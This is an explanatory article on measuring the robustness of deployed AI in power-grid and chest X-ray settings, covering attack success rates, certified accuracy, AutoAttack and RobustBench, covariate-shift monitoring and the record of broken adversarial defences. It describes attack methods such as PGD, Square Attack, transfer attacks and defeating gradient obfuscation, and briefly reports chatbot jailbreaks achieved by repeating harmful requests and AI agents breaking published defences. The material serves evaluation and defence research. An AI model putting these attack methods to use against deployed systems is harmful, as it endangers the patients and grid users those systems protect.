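# Measuring the robustness of deployed AI in high-stakes settings: attack success rates, certified robustness and the detection of covariate shift

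## What is measured when a deployed model is called robust

The robustness of a machine-learning model is how well it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. Inputs can differ because someone has altered them on purpose, or because the patients, machines or weather they describe have changed. Engineers measure robustness to each with different tools and report it in different units, so a hospital or grid operator learns very little from being told only that a model "is robust".

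*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a power grid dispatcher who checks the network every five minutes and an AI model that recommends a remedy when a line carries too much power, such as rerouting the flow or moving generation from one plant to another. If the model recommends an unnecessary action, someone has to pay for it, but a mistake that leaves a line overloaded is more serious. In the simulated grid of *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), a line disconnects after too many overloaded steps in a row, and its power moves to other lines, which can then overload too.

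Such a cascade can end in a blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes one that hit an area of about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Bad inputs played a part in it, though AI did not. An earlier account, *How and Why the Blackout Began*, starts almost four hours before the blackout, when inaccurate data disabled a tool for monitoring the grid. It would still be wrong to attribute the whole cost of a blackout to one bad recommendation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, traced the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to many interacting factors. That cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, so an assistant on a five-minute cycle can only help before a cascade begins.

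The other system is a model that labels chest X-rays normal or abnormal for a radiologist. Its mistakes can affect patients by influencing the radiologist's judgement. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 X-rays with and without the output of a sham AI program. For the four cancers that the program wrongly labelled normal, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7% when they read alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the wrong label. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only five readers and four cases, but a larger experiment on mammograms, also with a simulated AI, found a similar effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that wrong suggestions in that experiment cut the share of correct ratings by very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.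 False alarms also do harm. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings in clinical settings, mentions unnecessary CT scans and, in the worst case, a chest tube for a collapsed lung that the patient does not have.

### What an attacker can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Whether one exists for a given X-ray depends on which alterations are allowed. The threat model defines what an attacker can change and by how much, what they know about the model, and how many queries they can make, where each query means submitting one input and seeing one output.

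Tjhay and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts the measurements sent to the grid assistant. The attacker can falsify readings of generation, load and line flow, but cannot alter the grid itself or get into the secured system that holds the model. One of their attackers may change each reading by up to 10%, because earlier work had found that the grid's own error checking misses changes of that size. A line carrying 50 MW can then appear to carry anything from 45 to 55 MW. This attacker sees the scores that the model assigns to possible actions but not the model's internal weights. To learn which way to change a reading, the attacker raises and lowers it slightly and compares the resulting scores. That takes two queries per reading, so with 100 readings each step of the attack takes 200 queries. Someone who has stolen the weights can compute the same directions without querying the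 live system. An assessor has to check whether each of these assumptions holds in the particular control room being assessed.

The L∞ and L2 norms are the usual measures of how much an input has changed. If δ is the list of changes, its L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, and its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if an attacker alters three readings by 3, −4 and 0 MW, the L∞ norm is 4 and the L2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the threat model allows.

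The L2 and L∞ norms nearly agree on three readings, but they can differ widely on an image. An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 50,176 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 2/255, about two grey levels, gives an L∞ norm of 0.0078 and an L2 norm of 224 × 0.0078, or about 1.76. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. The faint change to the whole image is therefore larger than the single-pixel change in L2, but more than a hundred times smaller in L∞.

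The L2 norm is never more than √d times the L∞ norm. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses this relation to put the two kinds of attack on a common scale. A guarantee in one norm may cover very little in the other. On this X-ray, a guarantee that covers all L2 changes up to 0.5 covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.5/224, a little over half a grey level.

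### When the inputs change without an attacker

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct answer for a given input x, stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to receive older patients. The model then receives more X-rays of a kind that was rare in its training data, but the probability of each diagnosis given a particular X-ray has not changed.

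Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish covariate shift from label shift and concept drift. In label shift, the frequency of each condition, p(y), changes while the way it looks, p(x|y), stays the same. Their example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and answers, p(y|x), changes, as can happen when a new guideline recommends treating a finding that doctors used to leave alone.

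A monitor that checks only inputs cannot always distinguish one kind of shift from another. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. When flu goes from 5% to 20% of arrivals, the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%, and an input monitor may well raise an alarm for what looks like covariate shift. But the chance that a feverish patient has flu has also risen, from about 30% to 67%, so a model that still outputs the old probability is badly wrong. Concept drift is even harder for such a monitor to detect, because p(x) may not change at all. Dolin and colleagues concede that the assumption behind covariate shift, an unchanged p(y|x), usually cannot be verified without a separate test, and such a test needs correct answers, which hospitals often get late or never.

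### Three measurements, two of them in a fixed order

Attack success rate and certified accuracy both concern deliberate changes to a model's inputs. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack reaches its stated goal. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. The proof comes from calculation on the network or from a statistical argument.

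Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a shift and the monitor's alarm. A delay of twelve observations is an hour for the grid assistant and three days for a clinic that takes four chest X-rays a day. A monitor that sounds constantly has no delay, so detection delay is informative only alongside the average run length to false alarm, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Many hospitals could not state either number. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

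No formula links detection delay to the other two. Attack success and certified accuracy, though, bracket the same unknown quantity. Take 1,000 test X-rays, one norm and one budget. The model classifies 900 correctly. An attack breaks 200 of these, which leaves 700, so accuracy under attack is 70%. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region, succeeds on 550 of the 900, so certified accuracy is 55%. What the assessor wants is robust accuracy, the share of X-rays that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Every X-ray with a valid proof is in that group. No X-ray in that group can fall to an attack, so the whole group is among the 700. Hence

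certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The left inequality holds only if the verifier is sound, meaning it never claims to have proved a false property, and the right one only if the attack stays within the budget. Computing the middle term exactly is infeasible for most networks of useful size. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the general problem intractable, which is why researchers bound the term from above and below. The ordering can also reveal mistakes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses it as a check and finds that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, was higher than certified accuracy at every budget. If it had been lower, there would have been an error in the proofs or the code.

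How wide the bracket is can matter more than either end. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report figures for two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with an L∞ budget of 2/255:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
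| On adversarial examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| For provability as well | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The "about 0" comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds each. Even if the images were chosen at random, a true figure of up to about 26% would be consistent with that result.

An assessor who ran only attacks would choose the network in the top row. But its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 72.41%, and a better attack might later reveal that. The other network is proven to keep at least 65.08% accuracy on those images under any attack within the budget. It would therefore pass a contract that required 60%, but it has already failed one that required 70%. The top-row network is undecided in both cases. Its wide bracket leaves its robustness uncertain but doesn't show that it is weak, since the verifier may have run out of time.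 Narrowing the bracket lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than nine points, and a hospital would see that loss every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

The ordering is easy to misuse when its two ends are calculated differently. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the attack succeeds on 200 of the 900 that the model classified correctly, a success rate of 22%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 78%, which is a share of the 900 and not of all 1,000. Accuracy under attack is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, and this is the figure to compare with 55%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same mismatch, and it also sets its attack budget in L∞ and its certificate in L2 at the same numerical value. The paper acknowledges both problems and offers the comparison only as a consistency check, so its margins of up to 30 points do not reliably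 show the true width of the bracket.

### Worst case and average case

Accuracy under random sensor noise averages over the changes that chance produces, while robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change within the budget. A toy model shows how much the two can differ. It adds up the 50,176 pixels of an X-ray with weights of equal size and calls the image abnormal when the sum passes a threshold. Suppose each pixel moves up or down by a fixed amount, and one unit is that amount times the size of the pixel's weight. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by 224 units, the square root of the number of pixels. An attacker who chooses each pixel's direction so that every change pushes the sum the same way shifts it by 50,176 units. If an X-ray is 2,240 units from the threshold, noise will practically never change its classification, but the attacker can do so by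 changing each pixel less than 5% as much. Deep networks are not simple sums, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in them, with harmful changes that are easy to compute but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large.

Tjhay and colleagues saw something similar on a small simulated grid. Under random sensor faults, and under the attacker with the 10% limit, the assistant mostly kept more than 90% of its usual reward, the simulator's score for running the grid well. An attacker that had learned by trial and error when to strike and which readings to falsify cut the reward to below 30% of its usual level. Part of that drop may come from looser limits on the learned attacker, which could also replace readings with zero or a very large number. Still, the first two tests alone would have suggested that the assistant was robust.

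A good worst-case result is equally weak evidence about ordinary change. Suppose a new X-ray machine brightens every pixel by 0.1. This change involves no attacker, but it is almost 13 times the 2/255 budget, so a certificate at that budget does not cover it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that small-perturbation methods miss a wide range of natural variation.

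Training against attacks can even make a model less accurate when the data change. Models sometimes learn a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. Wang and colleagues find that adversarial perturbations in training often increase reliance on the shortcut, so accuracy falls once it stops holding. But L∞ perturbations helped when the shortcut was only moderately common in the training data, or when the feature that determines the correct answer was easy to learn. The analysis covers linear classifiers and synthetic data, so it is better evidence that such training can help or hurt than of what it will do in a hospital.

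Certified accuracy combines the two kinds of question. It takes the worst case over changes to each input, then averages over the test set, and a shift alters that average. Suppose certified accuracy is 70% for patients under 60 and 40% for older ones. With four younger patients to every older one, the overall figure is 64%. If a new referral agreement makes the two groups equal in size, the overall figure drops to 55%, even though every certificate is still valid and there has been no attack.

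## Measuring how often attacks succeed

To measure an attack success rate, an assessor decides what counts as success for the attacker and which inputs to include in the denominator, runs several attacks, counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds, and reports the result with an interval. Each of these choices can change the figure considerably, as a small clinical audit shows. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) further trained DenseNet121, a common image-recognition network, on 600 chest X-rays to tell COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs apart. Its accuracy on 150 test images, 50 from each class, was 89.3%. It fell to 62.0% when they altered each pixel by up to ε = 0.021, or 2.1% of the brightness range.

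### The attacker's goal and the denominator

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only when it gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that only one kind of error may matter in malware detection, because the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains little from the opposite error. Similarly, someone who wants to hide an illness on an X-ray needs the model to label the image normal. In the audit, the attacked model mislabelled 14 of the 50 COVID-19 images, an untargeted success rate of 28%, but it labelled 13 of those as the other pneumonia class and only one as normal.

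That 2% is not reassuring, because the attack was not designed to produce the label "normal". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared forcing a chosen label with forcing any error, using the same images at several resolutions. Forcing a chosen label took only modestly larger changes to the image, and the gap narrowed as resolution rose. An assessor who cares about missed disease should run an attack that targets "normal".

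For the denominator, let N be the number of test inputs, C the number that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and B the number of those that the attack breaks. Then

- success rate among first-correct inputs = B/C
- success rate among all inputs = B/N.

Published work uses both success rates. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of correctly classified inputs, while *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by the total number of inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an attack as successful whenever the prediction changes, even if the original prediction was wrong.

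In the audit, the model got 134 of the 150 images right (89.3%) before they were altered and 93 right (62.0%) under attack. The attack therefore caused 41 more errors, which is 27.3% of all 150 images but 31% of the 134 that the model had originally got right. The model got 38% of all images wrong under attack, but that figure overstates the attack's effect because it includes 16 images the model got wrong before anyone altered them.

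The count of 41 is correct only if no wrong answer became right. If two did, the attack caused 43 new errors. The totals are the same in both cases, so an assessor should keep the result for every image.

The denominator matters more when classes start from different accuracies. Gabriel and Yusuf report drops of 28 points for COVID-19, 20 for other pneumonia and 36 for normal lungs. As shares of the first-correct images, these are 14 of 50 (28%), 10 of 45 (22%) and 18 of 39 (46%). Nearly half of the healthy patients whom the model had classified correctly lost their correct label. (The three counts add up to 42 because they match a second accuracy that the audit gives for the same budget, 61.3%.)

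### How the attacks search

Most attacks try to solve one optimisation problem. Let x be the input, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel staying between black and white.

A one-step attack uses the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. It assumes the loss is linear and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). If the loss were linear, no other change within the L∞ budget would raise it more. In a deep network the loss curves, so one large step can pass over inputs that cause errors and land on one the model gets right.

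Gabriel and Yusuf used a one-step attack, and their results suggest that it missed many changes that would have fooled the model. When they doubled the budget to 0.043, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At ε = 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range, the model still got 34.7% right, about the same as guessing among three classes. A strong attack with that budget should push accuracy well below guessing. The 62.0% is therefore an upper estimate, and true robust accuracy may be much lower.

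The units of the budget are also uncertain. The audit rescaled the images before classification, dividing brightness by about 0.225. If the attack software added its changes after that step, ε = 0.021 was about one grey level rather than five.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here η is the step size, and P moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 0.008 and steps of 0.003, a pixel that starts at 0.500 moves to 0.503, 0.506 and then 0.509, which P reduces to 0.508. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel can reverse direction, which a one-step attack cannot do.

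PGD can still fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by 1,000 can therefore make the model look robust, even though its decisions stay the same.

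Their alternative loss takes the gap between the correct class's score and the best other score, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. If the correct class scores 10 and two others score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it. One defended model's accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD variant with cross-entropy, but 44.50% under the same kind of search with the new loss.

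An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute gradients directly. The grid attacker described by Tjhay and colleagues estimates them with two queries per reading, but on an X-ray of 50,176 pixels that would take more than 100,000 queries per step. Square Attack instead tries random changes within the perturbation budget, querying the model after each one and keeping those that increase the loss. Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image. It is worth running even when the assessor has the weights, because a defence that only obscures the gradients does not stop it.

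In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered input on a substitute model and submits it to the real one, so no trial queries are needed. The FAB attack looks for the smallest δ that makes the model wrong, rather than fixing a budget in advance. The attack succeeds if that δ fits within the budget, so a single run gives an estimate of the success rate for every budget.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

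AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one for each loss, with FAB and Square Attack. The settings are the same for every model, so an assessor cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The value of combining them is clear from one model in their evaluation, whose accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 79.28%:

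| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD variant, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| PGD variant, new loss | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| Broken by none of the four | 18.50% |

FAB failed on every image, and the black-box attack succeeded more often than either gradient method. Accuracy under the combined attacks is lower than under any single attack because they succeeded on partly different images. Averaging the four accuracies would have given 43%, more than twice the combined figure. The paper that proposed this defence had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them.

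Small departures from the standard settings also affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies were about half a point higher than the official ones. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an attack designed for a particular defence may do better.

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with fixed datasets and perturbation budgets. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also lists any lower accuracy that outside researchers find, and AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable.

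Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, catalogued the 186 robust models on the leaderboard in July 2026. These were the leaders:

| Images and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Success rate among first-correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
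| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a robust network after training, and no model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. For the first model in the table, *MeanSparse* also reports an accuracy of 78.21% under 50 steps of ordinary PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about three points lower.

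These models were all trained for robustness, which lowered their accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found them 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and budget. Models without such training do far worse under attack. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.00%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. The audited DenseNet121 had no such training before its main test, so its score would probably fall well below 62.0% under AutoAttack, although this evidence comes from photographs, not X-rays.

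Even a perfect model might not score 100% on adversarial robustness tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. A hospital likewise has to check whether a radiologist would still give an X-ray its original label after the largest change its tests allow.

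### Intervals, zero results and repeated attempts

A different set of 150 X-rays would have given a somewhat different success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a proportion p observed in n inputs, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 41 of 134 images, the 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 39%. Gabriel and Yusuf write that they used Wilson intervals, but their limits of 54.2% and 69.8% are equally far from 62.0%, as they would be under the simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson limits are 54.0% and 69.4%, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. It matters more near 0% or 100%, because the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes.

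The interval estimates how often this one-step attack would succeed on similar X-rays. Neither formula accounts for the attack being weak, and a stronger one could succeed far more than 39% of the time.

When two attacks run on the same images, comparing their separate intervals ignores which images each attack broke. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of the 134 images and another breaks 41, with 12 broken only by the first and 3 only by the second. The intervals overlap widely, but if the attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. This probability comes from an exact McNemar test, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses to compare attacks.

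If 300 independent attack trials all fail, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.99%. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success. Three hundred images from 30 patients do not count as 300 independent trials, since attacks on images of the same patient are likely to succeed or fail together.

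An attack with a 1% success rate will probably succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this is 63% over 100 attempts. Someone falsifying the readings used by a grid assistant that runs every five minutes gets 288 attempts a day, which would raise the probability to 94%. The test with 300 failures therefore does not rule out a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the next 300 attempts.

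These calculations depend heavily on attempts being independent. A model with no random component gives the same answer every time it receives the same altered image, so a new attempt needs a new starting point or a new image. Images also differ in how vulnerable they are. If one image in a hundred always breaks and the others never do, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, and only 1% of images have broken after 100 attempts on each. At that average rate, 100 independent attempts per image can be expected to break at most 63% of images.

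Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how repeated attempts distort comparisons between attacks on chatbots. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request and the second had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on a Llama 2 model by repeating each unmodified request 50 times. Success rates should therefore be reported with the number of attempts.

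They also examine errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A classifier's label is easy to check, but a written radiology report needs a judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

If the true attack success rate α is 50%, a judge that correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 30% of failures as successes gives a measured rate of 60%. A judge that correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures gives 46%. Both judges are right 80% of the time, so two equally vulnerable systems could appear 14 percentage points apart if the judge's errors differed between them in this way.

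### Perturbation size, image quality and transfer

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that the success rate alone is misleading in medical imaging because it leaves out the size and visibility of the change to the image, and whether that change also fools other models. They ran seven attacks at five L∞ budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255, on four datasets: tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. Four of their seven models were convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, and three were vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of it directly. They computed each attack on one model and tested it on every model of the same type, for 3,500 combinations in all.

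Besides the success rate, they measured the L2 norm of the change and two indicators of image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the brightness range with the average squared change. It is about 42 decibels if every pixel changes by 2/255 and about 18 decibels if every pixel changes by 32/255. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

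Average success rates hardly moved as the budget grew sixteenfold:

| Models | Attack computed on the same model | Attack transferred from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1–94.1% | 75.5–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5–100% | 91.4–92.8% |

Across all combinations, success rate had a correlation of 0.03 with L2 size, −0.04 with PSNR and −0.11 with SSIM. L2 size, PSNR and SSIM were closely correlated with one another, at 0.87 or more in absolute value, partly because PSNR is a function of the L2 norm for images of a fixed size. Transfer worked best when the attacker combined the gradients of several models, which raised the average transferred success rate from about 81% to 92.3%.

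These success rates may overstate the effect of the attacks. Curl and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet photographs, without any further training on medical images, and counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success. A model that guesses among nine equally common tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. The paper does not report accuracy on unaltered images alongside these rates, so many of the successes may be errors the models would have made anyway. That would also explain why a larger budget made so little difference. In Gabriel and Yusuf's audit, where the model had learned the medical task, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 34.7% as the budget grew, even under a weak attack.

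The study is therefore poor evidence that success is unrelated to the size of the change, or that attacks on medical models transfer as often as its table suggests. Its recommendation to report more than one number is still sound. A 60% success rate at 2/255 poses a different danger from 60% at 32/255, where a radiologist might notice the noise. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* makes this difference visible by plotting success against the perturbation budget, and separately against attack strength.

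*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* counts an attack as successful only if it fools the model and escapes a detector. If 60% of attacks fool the model and the detector misses 10% of those, the success rate is 6%. That figure holds only if the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

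## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence is a change developers make to a model, or to the steps around it, so that attacks fail. Testing it with a fixed set of attacks is not enough, because it may stop only those attacks and leave the model as easy to fool with others. An adaptive attack is a harder test because its designer knows the defence and tailors the attack to defeat it.

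Suppose a hospital rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before an X-ray reaches the model. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5, and it still does if an attacker nudges it to 0.541. Tiny changes don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and accuracy under attack looks excellent. But adversarial examples still exist. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can move the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the rounding turns a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1.

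Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can hide the gradient. A step such as rounding leaves no gradient or a wrong one. A defence that makes random choices produces a different gradient on every run, so an attack based on a single run is misdirected. A defence that feeds the image through a network repeatedly can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found other ways to estimate a usable gradient in all three cases.

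### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack, which only submits inputs and sees outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which also uses the model's weights.
- The success rate stays below 100% however large the budget grows.
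- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

None of these should happen when the attacks work properly. An attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack, and one with an unlimited budget could swap one patient's X-ray for another's. Even an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets every pixel reach mid-grey from any starting value. Every X-ray can then become the same blank image, which the model can give only one label.

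Square Attack beat both of Croce and Hein's gradient attacks on one defended model, which is the second sign. Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-ray model showed the last sign. That model had no defence, so the signs indicate a weak attack, whatever the reason.

A lack of warning signs in a defence's published tests does little to prove that the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) completely evaded a detector whose published tests had shown no clear warning signs, partly because its developers had reported so few results.

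### The record of broken defences

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and showed that attackers could evade all of them, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. A year later Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The claims held for the other two, which used adversarial training, meaning they trained the model on adversarial examples until it classified them correctly.

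Developers responded by testing more of their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

These are some of the defences from the two studies, all with an L∞ budget of about 8/255:

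| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under a better adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a similar, more probable one | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
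| ME-Net, which hides random pixels and reconstructs the image, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| A classifier with an adversarially trained detector for each class | 30% | 11% |

The first three rows come from Athalye and colleagues, and the others from Tramèr and colleagues. The first row uses ImageNet and counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. All the other rows use CIFAR-10.

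Some of these defences made the model less robust. In the 2018 study, adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy under attack, but adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30%. ME-Net had 32% accuracy, while the same network with adversarial training alone had more than 40%. In both cases the developers had trained against an attack that the defence weakened, so the model did not learn to resist a strong one.

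Nearly all of the thirteen defences that failed had passed adaptive tests, but the tests were flawed. Some developers had reused an attack built for a different defence, and others had given the attack the wrong goal. In the defence in the last row of the table, only the detector for the predicted class can reject an image. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, so it used much of its budget on detectors that could not reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks.

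The 2018 count is better evidence of how often defences fail. It covers all nine papers at one conference that met the criteria, so seven out of nine is a fair figure for that conference. The other count covers thirteen defences selected to illustrate different ideas, so it does not imply a failure rate of 100%. But Tramèr and colleagues did report all the defences they initially selected, including those that broke only partly.

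"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" expresses doubt that any automatic tool can replace a hand-designed attack. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences the paper examines, and in two cases it succeeded only partly where the paper's own attacks broke the defence completely. Many of the other defences, such as detectors, don't fit AutoAttack's format.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 later work had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. It also tested whether AI agents could break defences. The agent that did best on 24 textbook-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of 51 implementations taken from real research code, while another model broke 21% of the real ones. Those were models from early 2025, so the figures don't show how much protection messy code offers now. Of 211 papers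 that came with code, the researchers could get only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures were due to old software and missing instructions, and they leave outsiders unable to check the defence.

Brau and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle, in which a defence works against known attacks until stronger or merely better-tuned ones weaken it. Defences for language models have followed this cycle too, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts still routinely succeed where automated attacks fail.

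### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. It chooses the model's weights θ to

minimise the average over training images of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

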